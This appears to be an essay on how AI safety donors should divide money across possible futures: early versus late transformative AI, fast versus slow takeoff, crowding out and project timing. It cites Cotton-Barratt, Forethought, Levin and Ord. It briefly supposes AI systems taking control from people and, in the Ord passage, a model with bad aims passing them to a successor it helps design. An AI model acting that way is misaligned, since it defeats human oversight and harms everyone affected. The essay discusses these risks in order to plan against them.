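Sandberg noticed that a minimum cost per scenario forces a planner to concentrate on fewer of them. A small funder has a more basic problem, because paying for a fifth of a study may achieve nothing. But the funder can often pay part of the cost if other people might contribute too. *The one charity theorem* points out that in crowdfunding, nobody knows in advance how much others will give, so each dollar slightly raises the chance that the project reaches its target.

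If nobody else is likely to contribute, the donor can gamble. Shulman (2014), in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, suggests that small donors swap a donation for a 1/n chance of making one n times as large. With $50,000, the donor would get roughly a one-in-five chance of giving $250,000, minus the lottery's costs, which Shulman thinks can be modest. Although this leaves an 80% chance of achieving nothing, it is better than paying for a fifth of a study that nobody finishes.

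Minimum grant sizes also favour small funders. Most major funders don't make grants below the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for a fund that has since announced its closure. A $100,000 project can therefore be too big for most individuals and too small for most foundations, but a donor with $500,000 could fund it.

### When neglect is a warning

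A scenario may get little funding because nobody has thought about it, or because people have thought about it and found nothing useful to do. The p/R rule treats both cases alike. Sandberg mentions an alien invasion as another future whose likelihood nobody knows. Hardly anyone spends money preparing for one, so the rule would make it look like a good use of money, though it is hard to name a project that would help.

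The fix is to multiply p/R by how much useful work the money can buy, relative to the same money in the default. In the example, the unlikely scenario has a fivefold advantage, so it is still the better choice if work on it is more than a fifth as productive. But other people's lack of interest is evidence that the work is less productive. Suppose the donor starts with a 50% chance that useful work exists. If it does, there is a 20% chance that everyone else would have left the scenario with only $2 million, and if it doesn't, they certainly would have. The donor should then lower the chance that useful work exists to one in six, which shrinks the advantage from 5 to 0.83, slightly worse than the default.

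If funders have hardly looked at a scenario, they would probably have neglected it whether or not it was promising, so their neglect is weak evidence that it isn't promising. The evidence is strong if several competent people looked into the scenario and declined to fund it. A donor can often find out which happened by asking the funders.

The quality of particular projects can matter more than any of this. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, which gives advice to new grantmakers, points out that moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good creates $9 million of extra value, while getting a close call right might create $500,000. The p/R rule only compares ordinary projects. A donor who knows of a project in the default scenario that is ten times as good as the usual one there should fund it, because an ordinary project in the unlikely scenario is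 only five times as good.

### Money from later donors and from companies

R should also include money that will arrive before the scenario occurs. Cotton-Barratt notes that if nobody does a piece of research now, someone will probably do it later, so doing it now is valuable mostly because the results come sooner.

If both scenarios get ten times as much money in time, the unlikely one keeps its fivefold advantage, although a dollar today does only a tenth as much good in either. If the default grows to $2 billion and the unlikely scenario only to $4 million, the advantage becomes twenty-fivefold. But the default could be fast takeoff within a few years, with little more than today's $200 million arriving in time, while the unlikely scenario is brain emulation several decades from now, which will have received $40 million by then. In that case, a dollar for the default does four times as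 much good. So p/R overstates the value of funding scenarios that are far off, since other people still have plenty of time to fund them.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety policy, predicts that the AI industry's wealth will bring a great deal of new money, but slowly. It recommends that individual donors start new projects now, so that large funders have something to expand later. This could matter a lot for an unlikely scenario. In the case where spending on the default grows to $2 billion and spending on the unlikely scenario grows to $4 million, if a $500,000 donation also raised by five percentage points the chance that a later funder would move $20 million from the default to the unlikely scenario, that would add about two-thirds to the good the donation does directly.

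In at least one case, a large grant followed a small one. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that four people made through its platform in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. But Manifund was raising money and picked a success to show donors. One case doesn't show how many similar grants failed, or whether Timaeus would have found a first funder without this grant.

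R should also include AI companies' own spending, to the extent that it does the same job as the field's work. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable and to stop them misbehaving, and most of that work helps with whichever scenario the companies expect. If they do the equivalent of another $200 million of work on the default scenario, the unlikely scenario's advantage doubles from fivefold to tenfold.

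However, companies won't pay for everything the default needs. *We need unhobbled donors* gives the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation without losing its independence. Work of this kind can be neglected even though the scenario as a whole is crowded, and a donor who compares only whole scenarios would miss it. If independent oversight made up a tenth of the useful work in the default but got only $4 million of the $200 million, a dollar for it would do as much good as a dollar for the unlikely scenario.

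### Crowding out

Other funders often react to a small funder's grants. Crowding out happens when one funder's grant leads another to withhold money it would have given. If a foundation was about to give a research group $300,000 and a small donor funds the group first, the foundation may spend its $300,000 elsewhere. The donor has then in effect funded whatever the foundation chose next.

Count a dollar in the default as worth 1 and a dollar in the unlikely scenario as worth 5. If other funders withdraw a fraction c of each dollar the donor gives to the unlikely scenario, and move it to the default, the donor's dollar is worth

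5 × (1 − c) + c

With no crowding out this is 5, with half it is 3, and with complete crowding out it is 1, the same as giving to the default. The donor does worse than that only if the other funders spend the money they withdraw on something less useful or don't spend it at all. If the withdrawn money does no good, the donor should prefer the default once c is above 80%.

Crowding out is probably a smaller problem in unlikely scenarios, because there is less money to withdraw. The danger is that a funder who was about to enter will decide someone else has it covered. A small grant can also attract funding, by producing a report or a team that persuades others to join. If each dollar drew one more dollar out of the default, it would be worth 9. A donor can learn a good deal about which effect to expect by telling the likely funders about a grant beforehand and asking what they were planning.

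### Should large funders carry the strange bets?

Many people would give the opposite advice, because a foundation with billions can afford to lose a million occasionally on a strange project, while a donor who puts everything into one will probably have nothing to show for it. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026), an article by an adviser to wealthy donors, includes a figure that seems to support them. If 4% of risky grants are big successes, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of having none. Lewars suggests putting about 70% of one's giving into well-evidenced work, 20–30% into funds that make many risky grants, and at most 10% directly into long shots.

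The 82% figure is correct, but it describes the donor's own record. If 25 donors each make one such grant, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, the same as if one foundation made all 25. The people who benefit don't care whose grant it was. When a reader asked Lewars why donors shouldn't give everything to the option with the highest expected value, he called doing so defensible, but said he didn't want to recommend something so extreme without knowing the donor.

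A large budget also protects a funder less against unlikely scenarios than against risky projects. If a funder makes 25 grants for brain emulation and emulation never comes first, nearly all the grants fail together. For a better-than-even chance of backing a scenario that comes true, a foundation would need to fund at least 17 scenarios, each with a 3% chance. Nobody has a list of 17 worth funding, so even the largest funder has to accept that most of its money for unlikely scenarios will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

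*Against much financial risk tolerance* discusses an argument that small philanthropists should be more willing than large ones to take risks specific to a single investment, because each supplies only a small share of total giving. A commenter objected that small and large philanthropists have no reason to behave differently, since individuals together make up the whole portfolio. For scenarios, the objection is partly right, because a strange project has the same expected value whoever pays for it. But a large funder runs out of room to give much sooner, since it can fill the gap in the example with $8 million and then has to look elsewhere.

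The better argument for leaving strange bets to large funders is that small donors may quit after a failed grant. Lewars thinks most donors who took the same risks with their grants as with their investments would quit within a year, because a failed grant is embarrassing and hard to explain to a spouse or a co-founder. A donor who would have given $500,000 a year for ten years, but quits after the first, costs the field $4.5 million. Donors who expect to react this way should join a fund that backs many strange projects, even if its choices are a little worse than their own. Large funders also see more proposals and can compare them, which helps them avoid the merely bad ones.

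A small donor has to go by what large funders actually spend. As long as they leave the unlikely scenario at $2 million, the donor's $500,000 is worth more there than in the default. If large funders added the $8 million needed to fill the gap, p/R would be the same in both scenarios, and the donor would have no reason to back the unlikely one. That $8 million is only 4% of what the field spends on the default in the example.

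## When an unlikely scenario is worth more than its odds

A scenario's date affects how much an extra dollar can do in it. If AI transforms the world soon, other people will have had little time to prepare, so a donor's money will fund a larger share of all the work on the problem. An early scenario can therefore deserve more money than its odds alone would justify.

How much more a dollar is worth in an early scenario depends on how fast the field's spending grows. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Suppose the whole field has spent $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, $1 billion of it in the last year, and that annual spending then grows by 20% a year. The field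 will have spent about $4.1 billion if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, and about $26 billion if it arrives at the end of 2035. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given today does about six times as much good if AI arrives at the earlier date. If annual spending stayed at $1 billion, it would do only three times as much. So the case for early scenarios gets stronger the more money people expect to arrive later.

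### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt turned this into a calculation in 2015, when AI within 20 years was the unlikely scenario. He compared "AI soon" (roughly human-level AI within 20 years) with "AI later" (20 to 70 years away). He left out the possibility that neither happens, because current work would probably matter less in that case. If AI comes soon, researchers should work directly on technical problems, such as how to give an AI the right values, and may have to guess what kind of AI they will face. If it comes later, persuading people to enter the field could do more good, though it can take decades to have an effect.

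His simpler model, which I'll call the direct model, assumes that a donor's money has no effect on how much other people spend. With logarithmic returns, the small funder's rule applies again, and an extra dollar is worth p/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. He also allows for what he calls nearsightedness: people working long before the deadline know less about what will help. Comparing a dollar for early AI with a dollar for late AI gives three ratios to multiply:

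(probability, early ÷ late) × (relevance of today's work, early ÷ late) × (total work, late ÷ early)

Total work is the other way up because each dollar counts for less when there are more of them.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group. They discussed the probabilities before estimating them, but did not discuss the other three ratios. He used the last row of the table only in his other model.

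| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work expected, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so a dollar for early AI does about three times as much expected good as a dollar for later AI. The median odds of 0.22 mean only an 18% chance that AI comes early, assuming it comes within 70 years. If the other two medians are right, early AI is the better choice whenever its chance is above about 6%.

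The direct model leaves out something important, which is that work attracts more work. A first paper can persuade a student to write a second. Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work people have already done. Suppose the field has done $10 million of work on a problem, and a donor adds $100,000. The total is now 1% larger, and because growth is proportional to size, it stays 1% larger. By the time the total would have been $100 million, it is $101 million. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is in ten years or fifty. The date therefore drops out of the calculation. What counts is how much work people have already done, since $100,000 is a bigger percentage of a small total:

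(probability, early ÷ late) × (work already done, late ÷ early)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so a dollar for late AI is now worth about 1.5 times as much as a dollar for early AI. The early scenario would need a probability of at least 25% for a dollar spent on it to be worth at least as much.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The growth model favours late AI because it assumes 70 years of exponential growth, whereas attention to a problem usually levels off. It also treats the two problems as separate, although work on one surely draws people to the other. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent project in either scenario is better than a typical project in the other. He also concluded that funders of work for late AI should choose projects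 that will attract more people and money.

### How easily the answer flips

The medians hide most of the disagreement between the estimates. In the direct model, multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Those extremes are unlikely, since one person would have to give the lowest, or the highest, estimate of every ratio. A fairer test keeps the median odds and pairs every estimate of relevance with every estimate of total work. Of the 25 pairs, 19 favour early AI. In the growth model, only two of the five estimates of past work favour it. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for late work.

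The shape of the returns curve matters at least as much. With square-root returns, ten times as much total work makes the next dollar about a third as useful, instead of a tenth. The direct model's answer then falls from 3.3 to 1.04, which is nearly a tie. In the growth model, late AI's advantage rises from 1.5 to almost 5, because adding 1% to a large total is worth more than adding 1% to a small one. AI safety was a very young field in 2015, so the square root may have been the better assumption.

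When the ratio for total work, r, is uncertain, the planner needs the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r, because an extra dollar's value depends on 1/r. Suppose late AI is equally likely to receive $1 billion or $10 billion of work. The average is $5.5 billion, but an extra dollar is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about $1.8 billion, because a dollar is worth much more when funding is low. A planner who used $5.5 billion would undervalue work on late AI by a factor of three. Spending several decades away is harder to predict than spending in the next few years, so this mistake usually favours the early scenario.

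Cotton-Barratt distrusted explicit models, so he also asked which scenario people would neglect if nobody corrected them. People like problems that are close and concrete, which could lead them to do too much work on early AI. But they also hate to look silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance and AI doesn't come, the chance will look in hindsight as if it had always been zero. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger, and that the field was therefore doing too little for the early scenario.

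His early window runs to 2035. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of AI research now falls well inside it, so the scenario that the median researcher thought 18% likely is close to the default. A funder who asks today which date is neglected could therefore get the opposite answer, though this doesn't show that 18% was a bad estimate in 2015. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, and its other teams hedge across different dates.

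### What the future is worth at each date

Cotton-Barratt assumed that solving the problem was equally valuable whenever AI came. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill dropped this assumption in a January 2026 Forethought note, which compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk that AI takes control from people. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if people stay in control, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total:

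gain = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

P is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover. K is how good the future is if people avoid one, on a scale where a takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the funder acts. The first half of the formula is takeover impact, and the second half is trajectory impact.

Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.2. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002. Raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008, four times as much. A low K makes preventing a takeover less valuable, because there is less to save, but it is no argument against trying to raise K.

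To estimate K at each date, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Every probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the outcomes in the rows above it have gone well. In each cell, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
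| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values to start from | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain across different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| K, as Forethought prints it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

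Taylor explains her guesses for the top row. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. These add up to a 24% risk, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2045 she lowers the coup risk for the United States to 7% but raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 50%. K is highest around 2035 because takeoff is probably slower than in 2027 and China is less likely to lead than in 2045.

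MacAskill and Taylor agree on which date is best, but Taylor's K is three to five times MacAskill's, depending on the date. Most of the gap comes from the third row, where MacAskill has a much stricter standard for good enough values. The gap hardly affects the choice between dates, because the level of K cancels out, but it greatly affects the choice between the two kinds of impact. With MacAskill's K for 2027, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth about a fifth as much as with Taylor's.

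Forethought's arithmetic has a small error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than 0.14, so her 2035 future is 1.75 times as good as her 2045 future, not 1.93 times. The ranking of the dates doesn't change.

But other small changes would alter the order. If Taylor had put the chance of good reflection in 2027 at 66% instead of 50%, her 2027 future would be as good as her 2035 one. She describes most of her numbers as "illegible guesses". The authors say they expected, before the exercise, that later dates would have the better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic. They say that "using a slightly different model, or creating these estimates on a different day" could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the main point to be the conceptual one that people who compare dates by how much risk they can remove should also ask what the rescued future would be worth.

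### Who should aim at which date

Leaving probability aside for now, Taylor and MacAskill advise people trying to prevent an AI takeover to focus on scenarios where AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2035 only if they can remove at least 30–50% more risk in the earlier ones. They think experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately probably can, because the risk is higher if AI comes soon and governments will have had less time to notice it.

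Taylor and MacAskill doubt that most funders meet this condition. If AI comes soon, the field will be short of capable people rather than money, and funders would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the deadline. By 2035, new organisations will have had time to grow. A slower takeoff could also give funders a long time to pay for AI systems that do the work of human researchers and need no recruiting or training. So Taylor and MacAskill advise funders to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives nearer 2035.

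They also note that the resources of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have historically grown by 10–25% a year. Savings that grew at that rate would multiply by 2.1 to 6 over eight years. In the example at the start of this section, a dollar given today did about six times as much good if AI arrived in 2028 rather than 2035. A donor who saved for 2035 and earned 25% a year would make up nearly all of that difference. But few donors can count on 25% a year, and waiting has its own drawbacks.

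Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend aiming work on the quality of the future at even later dates, such as 2045. The value of this work depends on P, the chance that people avoid a takeover. P is higher at later dates because more people will have worked on preventing a takeover and takeoff is likely to be slower. It is unclear whether K is easier to raise later. People would understand the problem better by 2045, but those who worry about it today would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them.

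The advice to funders is about very large amounts of money. A donor with $500,000 doesn't have to find uses for billions, but if the field has more money than it can use, an extra dollar is worth little even from a small donor. The small donor needs projects that large funders can't or won't pay for. *We need unhobbled donors* gives two American examples. Most AI safety money comes as tax-deductible donations, which charities can use for lobbying only within limits, so donors willing to give up the deduction are scarce. The law also caps direct contributions to a political campaign at $7,000 per donor, so many small donors can together give more than one rich donor. Work of this kind may be short of money even if AI comes very soon.

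The same post argues that a dollar in 2026 buys things a dollar in 2028 cannot, partly because new organisations need years to earn trust. This is a reason to spend soon even for donors who don't expect AI soon. A donor who expects AI in 2035 could fund a new research group now because the group needs eight years to become good. Forethought agrees that donors would lose something by putting off all the work for later dates. Coefficient Giving says it moves quickly for a similar reason: organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

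*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), an older model of when to spend, reached a similar conclusion. It calculated that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, they were spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did only 5–15% better than spending just the interest. If that is right, a donor loses less from bad timing than from choosing a mediocre project.

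### Leverage still has to be multiplied by probability

Forethought estimates leverage and deliberately leaves probability out. Its results can't tell a donor which date to fund until the donor adds the odds.

Suppose a $500,000 grant could remove three units of takeover risk if AI research is automated in 2027, two units if it happens in 2035, and one in 2045. (These figures and the probabilities that follow are invented.) Multiplying by Taylor's values for the future gives leverage of 0.63, 0.54 and 0.14, so 2027 ranks first on leverage alone. But if the donor thinks the three dates have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 30%, multiplying by those gives marginal values of 0.063, 0.216 and 0.042. The marginal value for 2035 is more than three times that for 2027, and 2027 would need a probability of about 34% to match it.

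A donor can make the opposite mistake by funding the most likely date and ignoring leverage. In 2026 Trevor Levin proposed a way to combine likelihood and leverage in Multiplier, a newsletter from Coefficient Giving. He starts with when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be before or after any particular technical milestone. Following Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, he puts 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. He then multiplies each period's share by how much difference a person can make in it. Compared with 2029–2036, he puts that difference at three times as much before 2029 and a third as much after 2036.

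The table shows the result and, for comparison, a version that uses only Forethought's values of the future as multipliers. I rounded those values to 0.7 for the first period, 1 for the middle two and 0.6 for the last. The comparison version assumes that a funder could remove equal amounts of risk at every date.

| Period | Share of important decisions | After Levin's multipliers | After Forethought's values |
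|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 13% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 31% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 25% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 30% |

Both versions start from the same beliefs about when the decisions will come, but one gives the years before 2029 more than three times as much weight as the other. The difference comes entirely from the leverage figures, none of which are well supported. Levin took his from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey in 2024, and says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong. His reasons for favouring early dates are sensible. World leaders and others will pay more attention as time passes, and people can already guess which companies, techniques and politicians will matter if AI comes soon. These reasons concern how much risk a person can remove, which the comparison column holds equal. Someone who accepts both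 sets of arguments can therefore multiply the two sets of figures. Multiplying Forethought's values by 3, 1 and 1/3 for the risk removed gives the years before 2029 about 37% of the weight.

Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective through 2036. Without the leverage multipliers, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 18, so the degree is worth doing. With them, the student gives up 44 points and gains 17. The same calculation applies to a funder considering scholarships.

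Other replies in 2026 disagreed about whether the multipliers should be larger for early or late AI. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) argues that people working on AI risk may already lean too far towards early AI. Greenblatt replies that short timelines do have more leverage. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons on both sides and tentatively suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's own estimates, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that it will have arrived.

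Two of Delaney's reasons explain why people with the same timelines can disagree about which scenario to prepare for. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, and should concentrate on that. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may see little hope if AI comes early, and should prepare for later dates, when success is possible. In both cases, the same effort does most when success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose a piece of work doubles the odds of success in its scenario. An optimist with a 70% chance of success for early AI and 95% for late AI would gain 12 percentage points from work on early AI and 2 from work on late AI. A pessimist with 10% and 60% would gain 8 points from work on early AI and 15 from work on late AI. So a donor's choice can depend as much on how dangerous they think AI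 is as on when they expect it.

Most grants also do some good at more than one date, so a donor should judge each grant by its total value across all of them. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with kinds of work as rows, dates as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Here is a small example with invented figures. The last two columns show each grant's leverage at each date, multiplied by the probability of that date and added up. The first is for a donor who assigns the three dates probabilities of 10%, 40% and 30%, and the second is for one who assigns them 40%, 30% and 15%.

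| Grant | AI by end of 2028 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Donor who expects later AI | Donor who expects early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety plan using existing techniques | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| New research group | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Outreach to high-school students | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The safety plan ranks last for one donor and first for the other, although they agree on every leverage figure. Speed also matters. In December 2026 only two years remain before the end of 2028, and *We need unhobbled donors* says that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. A six-month wait would use up a quarter of that time. Large funders can move faster when they want to, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But a small donor who already knows the people involved could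 decide in an afternoon, and that speed is worth most in the scenarios with the least time left.

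## How planning for one default scenario distorts a portfolio

The argument for giving early AI more money than its odds suggest also applies to fast takeoff, and it helps explain why fast takeoff became the field's default scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make this argument in an essay on takeoff speeds. If takeoff lasts years, researchers will get a good look at the kind of AI they have to make safe, which could make their work several times as valuable. Everyone else will see the danger too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord could imagine as much public support as there is for tackling climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done until then. If takeoff lasts weeks, the world has to rely on work done beforehand, so today's research is a much larger share of the total.

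Suppose a slow takeoff would bring a hundred times as much work. With logarithmic returns, a dollar of research does a hundred times as much good if takeoff is fast, so fast takeoff is the better scenario to work on if its probability is above about 1%. If slow takeoff would bring only ten times as much work, the threshold is 9%. A researcher could therefore think fast takeoff unlikely and still sensibly work on nothing else. A reader of the forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether this depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, since a little extra work achieves nothing if the problem needs a great deal. The reply was that nobody's arguments about the difficulty are robust enough to change the answer much.

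Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited the advice to technical research. They said people choosing a strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is. In an invented example, fast takeoff has a 30% chance, and things go well 40% of the time if takeoff is fast and 70% if it is slow. A research grant that raises the chance of a good outcome under fast takeoff from 40% to 41% adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. A policy grant that cuts the chance of fast takeoff from 30% to 29% also adds 0.3 points. But a funder who assumes a fast takeoff will credit the research grant with a full point and the policy grant with nothing.

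A funder can safely assume a fast takeoff when comparing two research projects that help only in that scenario. The same probability multiplies the value of both, so leaving it out doesn't change which is better. The assumption distorts the comparison when one project helps in a different scenario or changes the odds of a fast takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People concerned about safety had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have trouble improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A slow takeoff looked so much better to Cotton-Barratt and Ord that they thought people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic route. They also worried that warnings about the power of self-improving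 AI could encourage someone to build it. They thought the field had taken in the advice about research, but perhaps not the advice about strategy.

### A default that nobody debates

The 1% threshold in the example makes the probability of fast takeoff worth debating. Hanson once debated sudden takeoff, or "foom", with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did. Years later, in 2017, work on AI risk had grown into an industry, but Hanson complained that he could find almost no recent discussion of how likely foom was. He said that even Nick Bostrom's book on the subject basically assumed it.

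Foom, as Hanson describes it, requires one small team to find an improvement so large that its AI can quickly find several more, while everyone else, including the other AI teams, improves much less. That AI then has to become better than the rest of the world combined at something decisive, such as stealing resources or improving itself. Someone could expect machines far smarter than people within ten years and still doubt that foom will happen.

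Hanson concluded that a low probability of foom makes work on AI risk much less valuable today. This doesn't follow if the hundredfold figure is roughly right, because research for fast takeoff would be worthwhile at a probability of 2% or 3%. But it would not be worthwhile at 0.5%, so his complaint about the missing debate is still valid.

There are also reasons to start early that do not depend on foom. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that AI which speeds up AI research will probably not cause an explosion but could still be very dangerous. Safety research might fall behind. A model with bad aims could pass them on to the successor it helps to design. If five years of progress happened in one, the small accidents that normally lead to regulation might not happen along the way. The first company to speed up could also gain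 a lead of several years.

Ord also thinks the default scenario has changed. In the older version, a single program rewrites its own code, and people have to specify human values perfectly before they switch it on. Today he sees a gradual loop of thousands of researchers and AI systems, in which people can step in when something goes wrong. A funder who still pays only for ways to get everything right at the first attempt would be preparing for the older version.

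### When a tilt becomes the whole plan

An argument about where the next dollar should go holds only for the current division of money. By Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimates, a dollar spent preparing for early AI was worth about three times a dollar spent preparing for late AI, assuming the problem would receive ten times as much work if AI came late. If the problem received only three times as much work, the advantage would disappear, since 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 is about 1.

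The case for funding work on early AI gets weaker as people act on it. Suppose early AI was going to get $100 million of work and late AI $1 billion. The two become equally good to fund once the total for early AI reaches $330 million, and after that the same estimates favour late AI. Early AI's best share of all the work is then only about a quarter, despite its initial threefold advantage. Someone who remembers only that "early AI is three times as good" will keep giving to it long after the estimates favour late AI.

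Cotton-Barratt wanted separate efforts for early and late AI. He warned against forgetting either one and against looking for a single strategy that would handle both well.

In *Broad timelines*, Ord similarly distinguishes hedging from betting. Hedging means giving early AI somewhat more weight than its probability warrants, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if AI will come early. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge a great deal and may have started to bet.

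Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Suppose returns are logarithmic and, at the same level of spending, a dollar does three times as much good in that early scenario as in the others. The field should then put 43% of its money into the early scenario, about double its probability. To justify putting in 90%, a dollar would have to do 36 times as much good there.

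Ord is just as critical of people who ignore the chance that transformative AI arrives early. A minister who hears that experts are unsure may pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the volcano next to the town will erupt next year. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, since it will probably last until AI is already changing the world, when only hasty responses will be possible.

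### Work that takes five years

Funders who bet on early AI first drop projects that are slow to produce results. Ord's examples include starting a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through the ranks of a government, and training promising students. Most of these look worse than quicker projects when judged only on the next three years.

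Ord's examples come from his own career. In 2009 he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Ord did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AI might come too soon for the book to matter. These are all successes, and plenty of other movements and research fields have come to nothing, so the examples show that slow projects can achieve a great deal, but not how often they do.

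Ord once thought there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that a new book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and the time readers need. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

The 80% is slightly too high, because a book's influence doesn't all arrive in the fifth year. If it arrived evenly between the fifth year and the fifteenth, the book would keep roughly 60% of its influence on Ord's odds, which give a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038. That is still a modest loss for a project that could be several times as good as the alternative.

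Ord notes that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes quick work more valuable. In some cases, this effect is larger than that of the chance that a longer project finishes too late. The table combines the two effects by comparing a five-year project with one that produces its benefit immediately and helps equally whenever AI comes. The second column uses the odds that Greenblatt gave in his reply to Ord.

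| | Ord | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives within five years | 20% | 50% |
| Value that a five-year project keeps | 80% | 50% |
| Value it keeps if work for early AI does three times as much good | 57% | 25% |

On Ord's odds, the slow project must be 1.75 times as good as the quick one to be worth choosing, even with the tripled value of early work. On Greenblatt's odds, it must be four times as good. The gap somewhat overstates their disagreement, because Greenblatt's milestone is the full automation of AI research, which would probably come before the civilisation-wide changes Ord has in mind. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the date. In the interview with Wiblin, he says a slow project that would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact could lose half its value and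 still easily be the better choice. Few projects are that good, but a rule against anything that takes more than two years would exclude those too.

Fear of looking silly also plays a part. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought it was holding back work on early AI. Ord thinks it now discourages long projects, because people imagine spending years on something that AI suddenly makes pointless. He says that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't make the original decision wrong.

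### Plans made for today's world

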